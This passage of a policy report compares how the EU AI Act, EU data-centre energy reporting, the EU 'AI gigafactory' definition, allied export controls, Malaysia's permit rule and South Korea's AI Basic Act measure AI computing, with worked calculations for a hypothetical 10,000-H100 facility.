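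New chips would be the easiest place to start, because manufacturers could record them before shipping. Governments would have to find existing chips, then track resales, repairs and scrapped servers. Governments could confirm locations through inspections. Scher and Thiergart also describe verifying a chip's rough location by how quickly it responds to a set of distant servers, but anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the responses.

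A registry has to define a chip rather than a cluster, and gaming cards would be a problem for it, as they are for the draft treaty. A registry also does not show what the chips are doing. Meters built into chips would count their operations, but Ansari rates these meters as still needing research. Leading chip makers might take 18 months to four years to develop them, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Until then, a government that wants to regulate large training runs still has to decide which registered chips count as one cluster.

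MIRI's draft combines the two approaches. Inspectors would track new AI chips from the factory, but the register of existing chips would cover only those in clusters above the limit. Scher and colleagues considered registering every chip as powerful as an H100 but decided against it, because they expected few to remain outside clusters once governments had found the clusters. That argument looks weaker since MIRI pointed out in April 2026 that the cluster definition would be hard to enforce against many small groups of chips.

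## How Europe and other jurisdictions set their thresholds

The threshold in the European Union's AI Act is based on the number of operations used to train a model, wherever the machines are, and the EU's energy rules measure a data centre by its electrical power. The EU does not require owners to report clusters by their computing power. It also has a legal definition of an "AI gigafactory", which helps decide who can receive public money. South Korea also uses training operations, while Malaysia follows the American method of listing chips.

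| Rule | What it measures | Threshold | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Operations used to train a model | More than 10^25 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| EU data-centre reporting | Installed IT power | 500 kilowatts or more | June 2024 |
| EU "AI gigafactory" definition | Ability to handle very large models | No number | January 2026 |
| Malaysian permit rule | Performance of each chip | Listed parameters | July 2025 |
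| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Operations used to train a model | 10^26 or more | January 2026 |

### Training compute in the EU's AI Act

The EU uses two thresholds for training compute. The lower one, 10^23 operations, is one criterion for classifying a model as "general-purpose". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the model must also be able to generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Companies that provide general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

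The higher threshold applies to models with "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, officials presume that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must also address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

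A provider whose model exceeds the training-computation threshold of 10^25 can still argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

These duties do not depend on where the provider trained the model or who owned the chips. A developer that splits a training run among three cities has to add up the operations from all three, so the EU does not need to decide whether the sites form one cluster. As under the US state laws that use training compute, a cloud company that only owns the chips has no duties under this part of the Act.

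The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported the start of enforcement in 2026. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

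### How to estimate training compute

In guidelines issued in July 2025, the European Commission (2025) describes two ways to estimate the number of operations. A provider can start from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the running time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is the average share of that peak that the provider achieves. For example, an H100 has a peak dense 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At 50 per cent of that speed, 10,000 H100s perform 10^25 operations in about 23 days.

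The other method starts from the model. For many language models, the number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The European Commission used both methods to choose the lower threshold of 10^23. It looked at eight models with around a billion parameters each and found that seven took at least 10^23 operations to train. The results show that training compute is a loose guide to size. A model with 600 million parameters exceeded the threshold, at 1.3 × 10^23, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, while a model with 3.8 billion parameters fell below it, at 7.5 × 10^22, because it was trained on only 3.3 trillion.

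Providers must count every operation equally, whatever its precision, as in MIRI's draft treaty. This makes sense for a model because training it on the same data takes about the same number of operations at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit.

The hardware formula can still go wrong if the provider guesses how much of the peak speed it achieved. DeepSeek's V3 model is a good test because DeepSeek published both the chip time, about 2.8 million hours on H800s, and the details of the model. V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and uses 37 billion parameters for each one. These are the results of different calculations:

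| Basis of the estimate | Operations |
|---|---|
| Parameters used for each token | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Chip-hours, assuming 50 per cent of 16-bit peak | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| Chip-hours, assuming 50 per cent of 8-bit peak | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| All of the model's 671 billion parameters | 6.0 × 10^25 |

The first estimate is the most reliable. It implies that DeepSeek achieved about a third of the chips' 16-bit peak speed. The last estimate is a mistake, because V3 uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. The Commission recommends the simple formula only for some "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. The two middle rows differ only in the choice of peak speed. Either peak would give the right answer if DeepSeek measured its utilisation against that peak.

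The Commission accepts any method that, in the provider's best judgement, is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 operations could therefore have used anything from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, which is slightly above the threshold of 10^25. The provider must document its assumptions, so the Commission can check an estimate that falls just below the threshold.

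### Which operations count

For the systemic-risk threshold, a provider must count the operations used in the main training run, in fine-tuning and in generating private synthetic data (training data written by another model). If a provider generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the operations for all 100 count.

The European Commission does not count computation used for safety tests, failed experiments or public synthetic data towards its threshold. Nor does it count the training of the "parent" model in distillation, a technique in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. If a company used 5 × 10^25 operations to train a large model that it never released, then 2 × 10^24 to distil it into a smaller one, the smaller model would be far below the threshold, even though much of its ability came from the larger one. The Commission could still designate the smaller model based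 on its capabilities, but would first have to find out about them.

A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the new version if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If the original model has systemic risk and the company can't know or estimate its training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations instead. Ten thousand H100s running at half their peak 16-bit speed would perform that many operations in about eight days.

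### Whether 10^25 is out of date

The threshold dates from 2023, and critics, including EU governments, have urged the Commission to update it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it in the following months. At the time, the Commission had not committed to a change. The official text still gave 10^25 at the end of July 2026, after an amending law had postponed other parts of the Act.

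The critics are right that a threshold of 10^25 operations no longer singles out a few exceptional models. xAI's Colossus cluster, with the 200,000 accelerators it had in March 2025, could perform that many operations in about 28 hours at half its peak 16-bit speed. But a low threshold does less harm here than it would in a ban, because the provider can contest the classification. The main drawback is that the Commission has to examine more notifications, including some about models that nobody considers dangerous.

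The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a type of EU law that it adopts itself unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Article 51 lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for an update. More efficient hardware could justify raising the threshold, while better algorithms could justify lowering it.

### Electrical power in data-centre reporting

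The EU collects information about large computing sites to monitor their energy and water use. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) applies to data centres with an "installed information technology power demand" of at least 500 kilowatts. This is the total nominal power of the servers, storage and network equipment in the computer rooms, excluding cooling.

An eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 49 servers would use almost exactly 500 kilowatts:

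49 × 10.2 = 499.8

A site with 392 H100s could therefore stay just under the threshold if it had no other equipment, but in practice its network switches and storage would put it over. With GB200 racks of 120 kilowatts each, a site would exceed the threshold at the fifth rack. Thresholds in the American bills on data-centre power start at 20 megawatts, 40 times the European one.

Operators had to submit their first reports by 15 September 2024 and their second by 15 May 2025, and they now report every May. Each report covers the previous calendar year. If the installed power changed during the year, the operator reports an average weighted by time. For example, a site that had 5 megawatts of equipment for nine months and 25 megawatts for the last three would report 10 megawatts.

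The data centre's operator must do the reporting. In a colocation centre, where customers install their own servers in rented space, the operator therefore reports equipment that belongs to other companies. A customer with 5,000 H100s there does not report them, and the operator's total does not separate them from web servers in the same building.

Operators submit a separate report for each location, and for each data centre on a shared campus. One data centre can consist of several buildings. A training cluster spread over three cities would appear in three reports, with nothing to show that the machines work together.

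The reports include each site's owner, operator, municipality, floor area and energy use. The Commission and the country concerned can see this information, but they must keep it confidential and publish only national and EU totals. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive, member states must also require owners and operators to publish certain information about their own sites, apart from trade secrets and other confidential details. European officials therefore have something close to the register of sites that Executive Order 14110 was meant to produce in the United States, but the European data does not identify AI clusters or record how many accelerators they contain.

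### The 2026 rating scheme

On 21 September 2026 the Commission proposed public ratings for data centres. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reported that the scheme would apply above the same 500-kilowatt threshold and that the first labels should appear in 2027. The European Parliament and the Council had two months to examine the rules before they could take effect.

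Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* describes a draft of the scheme that would grade data centres from A to G on power usage effectiveness (PUE), which Beijing's draft standard also uses, and on a similar ratio for water. Smaller sites and those still under construction could take part voluntarily, and data centres that support defence or civil protection would be exempt.

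The labels would make it easier to compare individual sites but would be of little use for finding AI clusters. The grades depend on how efficiently a site uses energy and water, not on what it computes, so a bank's data centre and a cluster of 10,000 H100s could both earn an A.

The European Commission is also considering minimum standards for data centres. Its public consultation ends on 14 December 2026, and it plans to make a proposal in the second quarter of 2027 (*EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres*, 2026).

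### What counts as an AI gigafactory

The EU wants to help companies and governments build very large AI computing centres, which it calls AI gigafactories. Officials often describe them as having more than 100,000 advanced AI chips. A note from the Council of the European Union (2025) uses that figure as an example and compares it with 25,000 chips in the largest of the EU's existing "AI factories", which are smaller publicly funded centres.

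The legal definition, in the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), contains neither number. Under the regulation, which took effect on 20 January 2026, a gigafactory must be a "state-of-the-art large-scale facility" that can handle every stage of work on very large AI models, from development to large-scale use. It must also have suitable storage, networks, secure access for users, support services, and sustainable energy and water supplies.

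The regulation comes closest to giving a number in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law but impose no duties. According to one recital, future frontier models are expected to need at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI factories have. An earlier text from the European Parliament (2025) stated that those factories had up to 25,000 processors, which would imply 75,000 to 100,000 for a gigafactory. The Council removed the 25,000 figure from the final version, which therefore gives no fixed baseline for the comparison.

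Leaving out the number was sensible for a funding programme. The officials who choose projects can compare whole proposals, and a fixed count would have favoured a bidder with 100,000 old chips over one with 50,000 much faster ones. Applicants also want their projects to look large, which is the opposite of the incentive that export controls create for companies. They might therefore count every die in a package as a processor or include chips they plan to add later.

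A gigafactory can have several sites in one or more member states. The definition sets no maximum distance between sites and no minimum network speed. Four sites in four countries, with 25,000 processors each, could be one gigafactory for funding purposes, but under the energy rules they would be at least four data centres. Under Executive Order 14110, they would have been four clusters. If the processors were H100s, none of the four would have reached the order's threshold without counting sparsity.

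### Allied export control lists

Most American allies base their controls on the Wassenaar lists, which members change by consensus. The group had 42 members in 2018, including Russia, which can therefore block any addition. Agreed changes then take time to reach national law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018) brought changes from December 2017, including one to the computer entry 4A003, into American law ten months later.

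The United States created 3A090, its entry for AI chips, outside the Wassenaar process. Allies therefore have no duty under Wassenaar to adopt it, but they can add national controls. Britain, France and Japan did this in 2024 for quantum computers and some chip-making technology.

The EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea use the Wassenaar entry for computers, which relies on Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), the older score based on 64-bit arithmetic. Taiwan is not a Wassenaar member but models its control list on the EU's. In June 2025 it also added Huawei and the Chinese chip manufacturer SMIC to its list of restricted buyers, which controls exports by customer instead of chip performance.

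It is less clear which of the five have also added a threshold like TPP for AI chips. The EU's 2025 revision added some advanced computing chips, including certain programmable ones, so exporters can't safely assume that the computer entry is the only relevant one. They also need to check the electronics category of each national list.

A country that relied on the computer entry alone would control the wrong AI servers. This table compares servers with eight H100s and eight B300s, assuming that the accelerators in each share memory and have the weight for ordinary processors:

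| Server | Aggregate TPP | APP (weighted teraflops) | Above the limit of 70? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s | 127,000 | 160 | Yes |
| Eight B300s | 432,000 | 3 | No |

NVIDIA removed most of the 64-bit arithmetic from the B300 to make room for faster 4-bit arithmetic. The newer server has more than three times the TPP, but its APP would be too low for the entry even with the higher weight for vector processors.

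The gap matters less than it seems because US rules still apply to American chips abroad. A German company needs an American licence to send an NVIDIA server to China, whatever the EU's list contains. The allies' own lists would matter more for accelerators designed and made without American technology, or if the US relaxed its rules and an ally wanted to keep stricter ones.

### Malaysia's permit rule

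Malaysia introduced its own control on AI chips of US origin on 14 July 2025, amid American concern that companies were sending NVIDIA chips to China through Southeast Asia. The trade ministry (MITI) announced in *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) that all exports of these chips, and all shipments of them through Malaysia, needed a permit.

The legal text differs from the ministry's description, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025). On a plain reading, an exporter must notify the government only if it knows or has reason to suspect that someone may use the chips in connection with weapons of mass destruction. The notice is due at least 30 days before shipment, and officials then decide whether the exporter needs a permit. The text also covers chips from any country, while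 the ministry mentioned only American ones.

A distributor in Kuala Lumpur that wanted to send 100 H100s to a bank in Thailand, with no reason to suspect a link to weapons, would need a permit under the ministry's announcement. The directive, read literally, would not require even a notice. If the distributor were instead selling Huawei accelerators to a buyer it had reason to suspect, the directive could apply but the announcement would not. The law firm was unsure whether the ministry would demand notice in every case, so a cautious exporter would ask the ministry first.

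Malaysia's item codes closely follow the American ones. Chips are in 3U090, computers containing them are in 4U090, and other codes use ".u" where the US list has ".z". This suggests Malaysia borrowed the American definitions, which makes classification easier for a company that already has a US code for its product. The Sun's *Malaysia requires permits for US origin AI chip exports to tighten regulations* reported that the government was still considering whether to add the chips to its main list of strategic items.

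Companies that knowingly break the rule face fines of up to 20 million ringgit, and individuals can go to prison for up to ten years. But the rule covers only chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it, so a Malaysian data centre needs no local permit to rent its chips to a Chinese company.

### South Korea's AI law

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to AI systems whose training took at least 10^26 operations, a threshold the government set by decree. Under the decree, coverage also depends on whether the system uses the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Developers of covered systems must assess and reduce risks and be able to respond to safety incidents.

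Korea's threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the EU's. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would be presumed to have systemic risk in the EU but would be well below the Korean threshold. California and New York also use 10^26, so a developer could use one estimate for these two states and Korea if it checked which operations count under each law.

### One building under the main definitions

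A building with 10,000 H100s shows how far these measures differ. Its chips have an aggregate TPP of about 158 million and perform about 2 × 10^19 dense 8-bit operations per second. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives a figure of 10.2 kilowatts per server, so the building's 1,250 servers draw 12.75 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling.

| Definition | The facility's figure | Threshold | Result |
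|---|---|---|---|
| US chip entry 3A090.a | TPP of 15,832 per chip | 4,800 | Every chip is covered |
| Wassenaar computer entry | APP of 160 per server | 70 | Covered if each server's chips share memory |
| US "supercomputer" | 669 petaflops at 64 bits | 100 petaflops in 41,600 cubic feet | Covered if enough racks are close together |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 2 × 10^19 operations per second | 10^20 | One-fifth of the threshold |
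| US remote-access rule | 158 million TPP, if all rented to covered customers | 12 million | 13 times the threshold |
| EU data-centre reporting | 12,750 kilowatts | 500 kilowatts | At least 25 times the threshold |
| EU AI gigafactory | 10,000 processors | No fixed number | Far below the intended size |
| EU AI Act | No figure for a facility | 10^25 operations per model | Reachable in 23 days |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | No figure for a facility | 10^26 operations per system | Reachable in 234 days |
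| Chinese standard GB/T 41867 | One set of machines under unified control | No minimum | An AI cluster, but with no duty to report |

The two rows on training assume 16-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed. Even with sparsity, the facility's speed of about 4 × 10^19 operations per second would have been below the executive order's threshold.

### What the differences mean for operators

The owner's duties depend heavily on where the building is and who uses it. In Germany, the operator would have to file an annual energy report. If a customer trained a model there for 24 days and released it in Europe, the customer would probably have to notify the Commission, but the building's owner would not. In Virginia, the operator has had no federal duty to report the cluster since January 2025, and would not have had one under the executive order's threshold either.

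If the building were in Malaysia, the operator would need a local permit only to send chips out of the country, and perhaps only in suspicious cases. The most demanding rule it faced would be the American one, which would require a licence to rent more than 757 of the 10,000 H100s to Chinese companies.

An operator with sites in several countries can't calculate one legal measure from another. It can calculate all of them from a single inventory if it records the model, number and location of its chips, the power of its servers, and which customers used which chips for how long. Keeping only the totals that each regulator wants wouldn't be enough, because a total in kilowatts can't be converted into a number of chips.

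### What they mean for comparing countries

Governments that compare their reports could easily misread them. Suppose the operator replaced its 10,000 H100s with 4,000 GB200 accelerators in 72-chip racks:

| Measure | 10,000 H100s | 4,000 GB200 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate TPP | 158 million | 160 million |
| Dense 8-bit operations per second | 2 × 10^19 | 2 × 10^19 |
| Processors | 10,000 | 4,000 |
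| IT power | 12.75 megawatts | 6.7 megawatts |

A regulator tracking TPP would see almost no change, but one tracking power would see a drop of nearly half, and one counting processors would see a drop of 60 per cent.

National totals have the same problem on a larger scale. A megawatt of IT power can run about 780 H100s, with a combined 12 million TPP, or about 600 GB200 accelerators, with a combined 24 million. It can also run ordinary servers with no accelerators. Comparing Europe's published totals in megawatts with China's in exaflops therefore requires knowing what share of the equipment is for AI, which chips it uses and at what precision China counted.

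Reports about models can't be added to reports about buildings either. If a model is trained in Texas and released in Europe, it comes under the AI Act, but the energy used to train it doesn't appear in Europe's energy data. That data does include European data centres that only run finished models, which may have no connection to any model their owners have to report.

Countries could make their figures comparable without agreeing on a threshold if each kept its own legal measure and also asked for the number of accelerators of each model at a site. Anyone could then use those counts and public data sheets to calculate TPP, operations per second or approximate power. The EU could add this question to its existing yearly reporting system, though it would be asking for commercially sensitive information under a law written to save energy.
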